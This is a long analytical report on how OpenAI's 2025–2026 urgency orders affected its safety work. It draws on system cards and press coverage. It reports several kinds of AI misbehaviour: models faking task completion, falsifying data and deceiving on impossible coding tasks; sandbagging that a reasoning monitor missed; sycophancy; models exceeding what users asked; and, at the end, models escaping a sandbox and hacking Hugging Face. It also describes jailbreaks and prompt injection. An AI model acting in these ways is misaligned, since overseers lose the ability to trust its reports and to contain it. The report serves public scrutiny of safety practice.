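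OpenAI's executives gave a calmer explanation of the code red. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" at a conference on 9 December, and said this was "actually quite refreshing" for a company doing "a bazillion things". *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he presented it as a standard practice that many businesses use now and then. Simo and Mark Chen, the research chief, described it similarly that month. Altman told Kantrowitz that code reds were "relatively low stakes", although Kantrowitz had found the headquarters in a heightened state of alert.

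This account has some independent support. An employee who worked on ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding products told Kahn and colleagues that the mood was focused but not panicked, and that "we were starting to get distracted before". OpenAI had about 3,200 employees by then, and it had good reason to drop some of its projects, because in the months before the memo it had been working on a web browser, a video app, shopping, advertising and hardware.

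The executives could have wanted focus and also acted out of fear. They were explaining what a code red does, not what prompted this one. A company can be distracted for years before its leaders act, so Lightcap's explanation doesn't account for why they acted two weeks after Gemini 3 came out. Altman's view of new competitors as a kind of pandemic explains the timing better.

The choice of focus also settled an argument inside the company, at least for a time. According to Low's reprint of the Journal story, Simo and Friar had been pressing for more resources for ChatGPT. Simo wanted a faster and more reliable chatbot, and had told staff that OpenAI should help people discover existing features before building new ones. Many researchers cared more about progress towards artificial general intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had pushed hard for *reasoning models*, which work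 through a problem in steps before answering. These models did better on hard questions, but they were slower, used more computing power, and were often a poor fit for everyday jobs such as drafting an email.

Altman's order favoured the product side. The finance chief was also on that side, which suggests that at least one of OpenAI's leaders saw the chatbot's popularity as a financial matter. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied any conflict between the two aims, saying the company planned to spread the benefits of general intelligence through wide use of AI tools.

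Schechner and colleagues thought Altman was suggesting that OpenAI might have to pause its pursuit of general intelligence to survive. Simo later said in a February podcast that the order had mainly affected the ChatGPT and product research teams, and that long-term research had continued as usual (Makwana, 2026, *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again*). If she was right, OpenAI delayed some of its best prospects for new income but left its long-term research alone, which looks more like a company worried about its market position than one short of cash. But Simo was one of the executives who had argued for the change, and no researcher has publicly confirmed her account.

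### Thirteen weeks instead of eight

Altman planned to end the code red after releasing a model in January that was faster and had better images and a better personality. Eight weeks after the memo was 26 January. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that it had allowed more time for this code red than for earlier ones because of the holidays.

The code red was still in effect on 11 February, when Heath reported that Simo hoped a new model's release would end it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, and within days Heath reported that the code red was over. Makwana and The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends ‘code red’ focus on ChatGPT* both repeated his report and gave the length as nearly four months, but 1 December to 5 March is 94 days, or a little over three months.

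Later in March, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just killed Sora as company readies IPO and new 'Spud' model* still described the code red as active. Heath is the better source on whether it had ended, because he had interviewed Simo at length in February and an OpenAI spokesperson answered his questions for the March report. The code red's status made little difference to Sora, since OpenAI was now closing the app that it had meant to pause for eight weeks.

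Unlike Google's code yellow, OpenAI's code red had no known target to meet before it could end, such as a rank on LM Arena or a number of users. It ended with the launch of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI promoted partly on its reliability, one of the memo's goals. Fortune (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own count, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2. But its main attraction for business customers was its ability to operate computers and carry out long tasks by itself, although Altman had delayed work on some agents in December to concentrate on the chatbot.

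ChatGPT's audience grew during this period, though less than Altman's message to staff might suggest. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by mid-March, when Nick Turley discussed the code red on BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). That is at most an eighth more than the 800 million Altman had announced in October. At 10% a month, the audience would have grown by almost that much in five weeks.

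## What followed for safety at OpenAI after the code red

According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman's December memo told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", an instruction about how OpenAI trains its models. Ten days later OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, with a system card. Over the next few months it introduced age checks, retired GPT-4o, hired a new head of preparedness, gave up a plan for erotic chats, and faced a complaint under California's new AI safety law. The code red was in force for most of this time, but that alone does not show that it caused these events.

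### The order on user signals

The phrase worried people because of what had happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained that model heavily on users' choices between answers, and it withdrew one update within days because the model flattered people so much. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said on Reddit that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

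Schechner and colleagues described the new instruction as a call to rely more on the same kind of data, including one-click ratings from users, instead of professionals' evaluations. They reported that user signals had significantly raised daily active users on OpenAI's internal dashboards, an increase that a person who had worked on the model called "like a 'wow' bump". By their account, Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst side effects and could now benefit from the growth. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* interpreted the order more skeptically, as a decision to boost engagement even if that meant more sycophancy.

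OpenAI replied that it balances user feedback with expert review and testing. In training GPT-5, it used a safeguard that GPT-4o had lacked. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In the earlier business plan example, the flattering answer beat the frank one by 0.75 to 0.60 when user approval had half the weight. A sycophancy penalty of more than 0.15 on the flattering answer would reverse that result.

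The reply does not cover what happens when the experts and the users disagree. In April 2025 OpenAI sided with the users. It has since promised that testers' doubts can stop a launch, but it does not publish how much weight it gives each signal, so outsiders cannot check how it balances them.

Only those five words of the instruction are public. "Better use" could mean giving users' preferences more weight, as the reporters thought, or filtering out ratings that reward flattery. Altman's wish to top LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, makes the reporters' interpretation more likely. Nobody has reported how the training changed afterwards.

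### A launch that some staff wanted to delay

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, 29 days after GPT-5.1. That week, the Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who asked for more time to improve the model. It did not say that the employees were worried about safety, and they may have wanted a faster model or one that wrote better code. Even so, a delay would probably have allowed more testing.

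Simo told journalists that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Kahn also reported that business customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before Altman sent his memo.

The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 in late December and brought it forward. Even if the company had spent months on the model, it could still have cut the last two weeks. But Altman told staff in his memo to expect the model the following week, so if the date moved, it had probably moved before he declared the code red. Pressure from Google could have hurried the launch even if the code red did not.

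Simo denied that OpenAI had rushed, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). She said the company was improving on "pretty much every dimension of safety", and named self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Readers can check that claim against OpenAI's figures in the system card.

### What improved in GPT-5.2

OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) on the day of the launch. The card covers two versions of the model: Instant, which answers quickly, and Thinking, which reasons through a problem first. Google did not publish its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the day that model launched.

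OpenAI tested them on difficult conversations modelled on real ones, chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Graders checked whether each answer broke the company's rules, and the score is the share of answers that did not. Because the conversations are deliberately difficult, a score of 94% does not mean that 6% of everyday answers break the rules.

The mental health test covers users who show possible signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. The emotional reliance test covers unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The table below combines the GPT-5.2 results with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The GPT-5 Instant results are for the October 2025 version.

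| Test and version | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | 94.4% | 88.3% | 99.5% |
| Mental health, Thinking | 46.6% | 68.4% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | 98.6% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | 81.2% | 78.5% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm, Instant | no combined score | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Self-harm, Thinking | no combined score | 93.7% | 96.3% |

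Simo's claim holds for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its failure rate on the mental health test was 8.5%, down from 31.6% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and its failure rate on emotional reliance was 4.5%, down from 21.5%. It matched or beat GPT-5.1 Thinking in all 11 categories of forbidden content.

Both versions also became much better at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. On one test, Instant's score rose from 57.5% to 99.7%. OpenAI cautioned that the test came from the same data it used for training, so the result does not show how the model would handle new attacks.

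### What got worse

Instant's results were more mixed. It improved on mental health and slightly on self-harm, but its score for emotional reliance fell a little. OpenAI had written in the card that the GPT-5.2 models "especially improve" in that area. Instant's failure rate on the emotional reliance test had risen from 1.4% to 6.2% since October.

Most of that decline came with GPT-5.1, before the code red. OpenAI had acknowledged it in November and promised to investigate. The latest drop, of less than one percentage point, may not reflect a real change, because the test was new and unstable. The same August version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and 68.8% in the GPT-5.1 card a few weeks later. The larger drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI reported both models' scores in the same card.

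Instant's score also fell from 89.7% to 80.2% on hateful content and from 83.6% to 77.0% on harassment. Its resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, dropped from 97.6% to 87.8%, so it failed about five times as often. OpenAI attributed some of these failures to grading errors and the rest to a real decline on requests for help with illicit activity, which it planned to investigate for future updates.

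Before the launch, OpenAI noticed that Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text. It added safeguards to ChatGPT to compensate and reported that its tests suggested they helped. The fix was only partial, but OpenAI launched on schedule. It had also released a model with known safety declines before the code red. In November, it launched GPT-5.1 Thinking even though the model did slightly worse on hate, harassment and sexual content.

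The results on deception, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's own reasoning or actions to the user, were also mixed. In pre-launch tests with real users, Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of cases, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. But when testers removed the image that a question was about and demanded a strict answer format, such as a single whole number, Thinking answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI said this was because the model prioritized the format. Deception on programming tasks designed to be impossible rose from 17.6% to 25.6%, though OpenAI considered some of these cases harmless because the model had sincerely attempted the task.

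### What OpenAI left out of the card

OpenAI published no sycophancy score for GPT-5.2, although this was the figure most relevant to the order on user signals. The scores it published for GPT-5 in August were 0.052 for the fast version and 0.040 for the thinking version, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

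The GPT-5.1 card has no sycophancy score either, so the omission began before the code red. OpenAI may have kept running the test without publishing the result. The emotional reliance score is not a substitute, because a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot.

Mashable (2025) complained that the card gave little detail on how OpenAI measured safety. This criticism is fair for the tests in the table, which are reported without margins of error or the number of conversations. OpenAI also did not say how long the review took, which would be the most direct evidence of whether it was rushed. OpenAI based its conclusions about hacking and self-improvement on the final versions of GPT-5.2, whereas it had used near-final versions for GPT-5.1. This is slight evidence against a shortened review.

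OpenAI reported considerably less outside testing after GPT-5. More than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on that model. Microsoft's red team also ran nearly a million adversarial conversations and found that GPT-5 had room to improve at recognising some users in distress. The GPT-5.1 card reports no outside testing. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI named two outside testers. Irregular, a security company, tested the model's hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the model sometimes falsified data or pretended to have finished a task, but judged it unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming.

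Neither organisation is reported to have tested how GPT-5.2 treats vulnerable users, so the evidence for the improvements Simo emphasised comes from OpenAI's own measurements. GPT-5 was a bigger release and deserved more outside scrutiny than an update. Reported outside testing also increased from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, whereas one would expect a decrease if the code red had displaced it.

In April 2026 OpenAI added a section to GPT-5.2's system card on whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. The scoring method may explain part of the drop, but when staff examined tests of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, they found apparently genuine cases that the monitor had missed. OpenAI added the same kind of test to GPT-5's card that day, so it was probably applying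 a new measurement to older models rather than disclosing a bad result it had held back in December.

None of these scores can show what the order on user signals did. Customers already had GPT-5.2 when Altman gave the order, so any effect on training would appear mainly in later models.

### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, while the code red was still in force. GPT-4o was the model most closely associated with flattery, and some of its users were very attached to it. Its retirement is only weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to lose daily users, because OpenAI said few people still chose the model. No report connects the decision with the December memo.

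### Age checks and the adult mode

OpenAI was working on age checks well before the code red. *Building towards age prediction* (September 2025) described the company's plans to give teenagers stronger protection. In October Altman promised erotic conversations for adults, originally due in December. OpenAI needed the age checks to keep children out of this "adult mode".

At the launch of GPT-5.2, Simo delayed adult mode to the first quarter of 2026. She told reporters that OpenAI was still working out how to identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them. The company had begun testing its system in some countries. Adult mode is not on any published list of the projects Altman postponed, so Simo's explanation for the delay is the best one.

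OpenAI began rolling out age prediction outside the European Union on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it there within weeks. If the system estimates that an account belongs to someone under 18, ChatGPT limits sensitive content. Adults misclassified as minors can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity verification service. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) noted that the company was preparing to allow adult content. The safeguard protects teenagers whether or not OpenAI offers such content, but the plan to offer it also gave the company a commercial reason to finish the safeguard.

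In early March OpenAI delayed adult mode again, this time to put its resources into a more intelligent ChatGPT with a better personality and more proactive help, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI delays adult mode for ChatGPT as core features take priority* (2026). These goals resemble those of the code red, which ended at about the same time. That resemblance is the only evidence beyond timing that links the delay to the order, but the link is still stronger than for any other change in these months. If the link is real, the code red delayed a risky product rather than a safety measure.

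By the end of March, OpenAI had indefinitely shelved its plan for adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* summarised the Financial Times report that broke the news. OpenAI's board of well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age system also mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had around 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate would have given roughly 12 million of them access.

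The objectors won this time, unlike the testers who had doubted the flattering update in April 2025. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that criticism from investors and resistance inside OpenAI had been decisive. TechSpot linked the decision to the company's turn towards business products and away from "side quests", a turn that came after the December memo. According to Android Authority, OpenAI said it wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding about the product. The objections of OpenAI's advisers may therefore have mattered, but the case does not show that they could have stopped a product that investors liked.

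OpenAI kept age prediction after its plan for adult content ended. In August, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced that users the system estimates to be under 18 would automatically get a separate version with stronger protections.

### A new head of preparedness

In early February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, would become OpenAI's head of preparedness, in charge of its work on catastrophic risks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* noted that the job drew attention in late 2025 for its unusually high pay. OpenAI was evidently willing to spend money on a senior safety post around the time it was moving other staff to ChatGPT.

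According to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*, Altman explained the hire by saying that OpenAI was working on "extremely powerful models". Scandinaro wrote that there was "a lot of work to do, and not much time to do it". Neither man mentioned the code red in the quoted remarks. Scandinaro's influence would depend on his staff and on whether he could delay a release, and the announcement did not make either clear.

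### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Eight weeks earlier, it had reported that GPT-5.2 had no plausible chance of reaching the "High" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Altman said the new model was the first to reach that level, which meant OpenAI was treating it as capable enough to help someone cause serious harm by hacking.

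Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke California's SB 53, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks (incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage). It also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

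When a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards to prevent it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI answered that it did not need the safeguards. It interpreted them as applying only when a model combines high hacking ability with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had gone through the full testing process and had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had agreed.

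The case depends partly on what the framework means. OpenAI admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not seem ambiguous to him. Even if it was, OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. A framework does little to restrain a developer that can interpret it in the same report it uses to justify a release.

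OpenAI and The Midas Project also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule such autonomy out, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. The substitutes may have been good enough to support a cautious judgement, but if OpenAI was unsure, applying the safeguards anyway would have been safer. It had done much the same for biological risks, treating GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

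The December code red was still in force when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, but the order's known goals concerned ChatGPT. Nolan described the model as part of an effort to win back the lead in coding. Competition may well have hurried both projects, but there is no evidence that the code red affected the decision about safeguards.

California's attorney general can seek penalties of potentially millions of dollars. The office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public finding or fine is known to have followed. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the system card included a section on misalignment risks and the model's use inside the company. OpenAI also listed tests of its cybersecurity safeguards by the UK's AI Security Institute and outside red-teamers. It is not known whether the complaint prompted any of this.

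## The 2026 orders to catch up in coding and business sales

OpenAI made coding a company-wide priority in March 2026, just after the December code red ended. It had already been trying to win back the lead in coding with GPT-5.3-Codex. In the week of 9 March, Fidji Simo told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Google, which had far more cash, was also pushing to improve its coding models by April. Both companies were chasing Anthropic, whose programming tool Claude Code had become popular with businesses.

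### "Acting as if it's a code red"

On 16 March, the Wall Street Journal broke the story of Simo's speech to staff. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she told them, according to a Quartz article quoting the Journal. She also said that Anthropic's recent gains should be a "wake-up call". Sam Altman and Mark Chen were choosing which projects to cut back, and staff would hear their decisions within weeks.

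Reuters could not verify the Journal's story when it published *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment, according to another version of the article by Arámburo (2026). But The Information also reported the speech that Monday night, as Peers pointed out in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*. The account is credible because two outlets with sources inside the company reported it, although only a few sentences of what Simo said are public.

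"We are very much acting as if it's a code red," Simo said, according to Calcalist's *Code red*, which drew on the Journal. She did not formally declare one, and said she saw little sense in "declaring codes for everything". Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) nevertheless described her as having reiterated a code red. Such paraphrases may be why Tom's Guide still treated the December alarm as active later that month.

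Her order was partly an urgency directive and partly a change of strategy. Leaders immediately put one goal ahead of other work, but nobody reported an end date or a plan to resume the projects that lost priority. OpenAI also had an ordinary management reason to narrow its work. Current and former employees told the Journal that the company often moved computing power between teams at the last minute. It had also put the Sora team in its research division, even though the team ran one of OpenAI's best-known consumer products.

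In December, Fortune (2025) had already described Anthropic as a favourite of businesses, particularly of software engineers, partly because of its reputation for safety. Altman still put the chatbot first in his memo that month, but three months later his deputies were treating the business market as the emergency.

### What OpenAI closed

On 24 March OpenAI told staff that it would shut down Sora, including the app, the website and the service that let developers use the model. In December Altman had meant only to pause it. He also told employees that ChatGPT would not get video features, according to a Journal report cited in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026).

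Sora used a lot of computing power, and its downloads had fallen 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Closing Sora also ended the deal for Disney to license its characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Sora's researchers would keep working on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hoped would help with robotics.

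Smaller changes followed. In April OpenAI split up OpenAI for Science and moved its work into the company's model, product and infrastructure groups. Prism, a research tool the team had built, went to the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Quartz (2026) reported that the heads of the science team and Sora were leaving. OpenAI also shelved ChatGPT's adult mode in March, but advisers and investors had opposed it for separate reasons. The company had retreated from selling goods directly inside ChatGPT before the Journal reported Simo's speech, so the speech probably didn't prompt that decision. Altman indicated that OpenAI was keeping its plans for consumer devices.

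### The revenue chief's memo

On Sunday 12 April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new revenue chief, sent a memo about business customers. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) quoted from it the next day. Dresser wrote that business demand through OpenAI's new partnership with Amazon was "frankly staggering". She called the older partnership with Microsoft "foundational to our success" but complained that it had limited OpenAI's ability to "meet enterprises where they are". She meant that many businesses already bought AI through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers.

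She was harsher about Anthropic. She accused it of using accounting methods that inflated its *run rate*, an estimate of annual revenue based on recent sales. She also accused it of building its story on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". She predicted that OpenAI's more positive message would win over time. Microsoft declined to comment, and Anthropic had no immediate comment.

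In the passages Axios quoted, Dresser doesn't tell staff to drop a project or hurry a release, so the memo reads more like encouragement for a sales team than a second order. She listed "the right safeguards" as part of OpenAI's offer while presenting Anthropic's caution as a weakness to sell against. That pitch could be difficult to make to customers who had chosen Anthropic partly for its caution. The memo does not show that anyone at OpenAI weakened a safeguard.

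### Revenue as a measure of rank

The five questions about motive give different answers for March than they did for December.

| Question | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Google's launch of Gemini 3 | Anthropic's gains with businesses and programmers |
| Named threat | Google | Anthropic |
| Target | The top of LM Arena and similar rankings | The lead among developers and business customers, with no figure reported |
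| Work postponed or cut | Advertising, the assistant Pulse, some agents, Sora | Sora, and OpenAI for Science as a separate team |
| Near-term income given up | Some, by delaying ads | Little, since Sora cost a lot to run |

The last row is the most informative. Altman had delayed a product in December that was likely to earn money, but the one he closed in March used scarce computing power for little return, and the freed capacity could go to products that businesses pay for. The closure cost OpenAI a $1 billion investment from Disney that it had not yet received. But Field (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, reported that OpenAI was raising another $10 billion at about the same time, bringing its latest funding round to more than $120 billion.

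Altman's own words also suggest financial pressure. On the day he announced Sora's closure, he told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to focus on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale", according to The Information. OpenAI was considering going public as early as the last quarter of the year. It had cut its infrastructure plans to $600 billion by 2030, Futurism's *Code Crimson* reported, but that was still 30 times its 2025 revenue of $20 billion. If its leaders already knew about the missed revenue and user targets that the Journal reported in April, they had another reason to worry about revenue.

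Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, took the same view. He told Tech Brew that businesses offered OpenAI larger and more predictable revenue, and that coding had a clearer return on investment.

But in her best-known remarks, Simo pointed to Anthropic's progress as the wake-up call and said she wanted OpenAI to lead again among developers. That is direct evidence of rank fear. Google's advertising executives, by contrast, had pointed to a missed forecast in 2019. Dresser's complaint about Anthropic's run rate helps explain how the two fears were connected at OpenAI. The company had reason to dispute a competitor's accounts because investors preparing for a share sale would compare the two companies by revenue. A company that only needed more sales would have had little reason to do so.

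In March, OpenAI was therefore motivated by both revenue and the fear of losing its lead, with separate evidence for each. The revenue motive is much clearer than it was in December, when the main evidence for it was an earlier note about "economic headwinds". OpenAI still feared falling behind, but now to a different competitor, in a market where sales decide who is ahead.

### Faster releases and safety staff

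OpenAI released a major update to Codex on 16 April, about five weeks after Simo's speech. The update let Codex work in the background on a user's computer, clicking and typing with its own cursor. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI ratchets up Codex’s agentic capabilities to rival Claude Code* (2026) presented the update as a direct response to Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later and promoted it in *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) for writing code, analysing data and operating software.

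When Altman spoke to staff on 24 March, OpenAI had just completed initial development of its next major model, codenamed Spud. If Spud was GPT-5.5, as the timing suggests, the company took 30 days to finish, test and release it, though some of the safety work may have started earlier.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before the UK's AI Security Institute could verify the final safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. In six hours of expert work, the institute's testers had developed a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that got the model to help with every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't confirm that the final ones worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

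OpenAI had some other evidence that the changes helped. Its final safeguards blocked every serious hacking jailbreak that a separate group of outside red-teamers had found and OpenAI verified. This shows that OpenAI had fixed known attacks, but a new test by the people who had just broken the system would have been better evidence, and a short delay might have allowed one. No report connects the decision with the push into coding, and outsiders know about the gap in testing only because OpenAI disclosed it in the system card.

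The rest of the card was mixed. On difficult cybersecurity requests taken from real use, GPT-5.5 scored 0.928 and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.964, so GPT-5.5 failed about 7% of the time, twice as often as the older model. It did slightly better than the older model on invented requests. In most categories of tests based on OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.5 appeared slightly more *misaligned*, or inclined to act against its users' or developer's intentions. OpenAI found no severe cases in GPT-5.5 or in earlier models.

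OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5.6, widely on 9 July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the model's safeguard testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. The company's automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a standard type of chip. That figure doesn't show how many days the review took, since 10,000 such chips could do the work in under three days, but it was a substantial commitment for a company short of computing power. OpenAI also said its hacking safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before.

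Those safeguards deal mainly with people who misuse the model. GPT-5.6 was also more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in coding tasks, though OpenAI said this was still rare. This matters more in a coding agent than in a chatbot because an agent can change files and run programs. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, which delayed the wide release and allowed more testing.

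The clearest evidence that speed was making safety work harder is a July memo from Chen to staff, which Zeff (2026) saw and reported in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that "release cycles have come down greatly", so the company had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He did not blame the March order, and the launch dates do not show a steady acceleration after it. GPT-5.4 came 84 days after GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 came 49 days after that, and the wide release of GPT-5.6 came another 77 days later. Chen may have been comparing 2026 with the period of more than a year when GPT-4o remained the default model.

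The memo also announced that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Chen had taken over responsibility for safety when Altman gave it up in March, so he was in charge of both the research that produced new models and the teams that checked them. He was also helping to decide which projects to cut.

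Chen argued that the new structure would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. That could be an improvement, because a model is easier to change during training than in the week before its release. Critics argued that a safety team inside a research division has less independence and less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, but they cited no example of a blocked objection. The two arguments concern different stages, so safety staff may gain influence early on and lose it at release, when a disagreement with the head of research matters most.

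OpenAI had also been reorganising its safety teams before the March order, and disbanded one of them, Mission Alignment, in February. Gizmodo noted that there was no direct evidence that Heidecke's departure was part of an effort to cut safety procedures to launch products faster.

By late August, Simo, Dresser and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, had left the company, eWeek reported. In April, Lightcap had moved to a role that included selling software to businesses through a joint venture with private equity firms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over Simo's product teams and later the company's sales strategy. Altman had put Brockman in charge of security in March, so if he kept that job, he was responsible for both selling OpenAI's products and securing them.

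### Google's coding push

Google was chasing the same competitor. According to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war*, it planned to spend more than $180 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 but, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, did not have to keep raising funds.

Sergey Brin addressed hundreds of employees at a town hall in April, around the time Anthropic previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. A person familiar with his remarks told Cai that Brin had urged Google DeepMind to move faster. The Information also reported a memo in which Brin told the division's staff that "we must urgently bridge the gap" in AI agents to "win the final sprint", as quoted by TechRadar. Brin also wrote that "every Gemini engineer must be forced to use internal agents" for complex tasks, according to The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic*.

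Google also formed what The Information called a strike team to improve its coding models. Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's technology chief, were directly involved, according to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*. The team put more emphasis on models that were trained on Google's private code and meant for its own engineers. Google declined to answer Cai's questions about Brin's recent involvement.

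This is a fairly clear case of a company acting out of fear of falling behind its competitors. Brin wrote about a gap and a race, and a model used only inside the company brings in no sales directly. By August Google had also delayed its new flagship Gemini model by two months because it still trailed competitors in areas such as coding. A company anxious for immediate income would have had a reason to sell the model as it was. Google did want more revenue from AI, and Kavukcuoglu, who took charge of DeepMind that month, had worked closely with Google's cloud business. But Google's case shows that a company can issue an urgent order to catch up in coding without being short of cash, so OpenAI's financial problems may have added to its urgency but were not necessary for it.

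Google could not quickly solve its problem with money either. Two of Cai's sources said that coding had received too few resources because computing capacity was limited and Gemini's many project leaders disagreed. Kavukcuoglu's promotion gave one person the final say. Some researchers had been free to pursue work unrelated to Gemini, and the promotion made them fear that commercial interests would now determine what they studied.

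Cai reported no change in safety testing or in the staff who do it. The two-month delay was meant to improve performance, though it also gave Google more time for tests. Brin was steering resources towards *recursive self-improvement*, the "takeoff" of his 2025 note, and apparently saw better internal coding agents as a step towards it. Google's 2023 promise to publish safety reports covered major public releases, so it would not cover a powerful coding model that only Google's engineers used, even if they were using it to build the next Gemini.

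## Urgent orders to slow down for safety

In the second half of 2026, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic used the executive authority behind a code red to pause or delay work rather than speed it up. OpenAI paused parts of its training in the summer and again in September. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of training for its next model. OpenAI had previously declared a code orange in spring 2025 to protect users from ChatGPT's flattery, but that order is not known to have halted any research.

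### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI models being tested broke out of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

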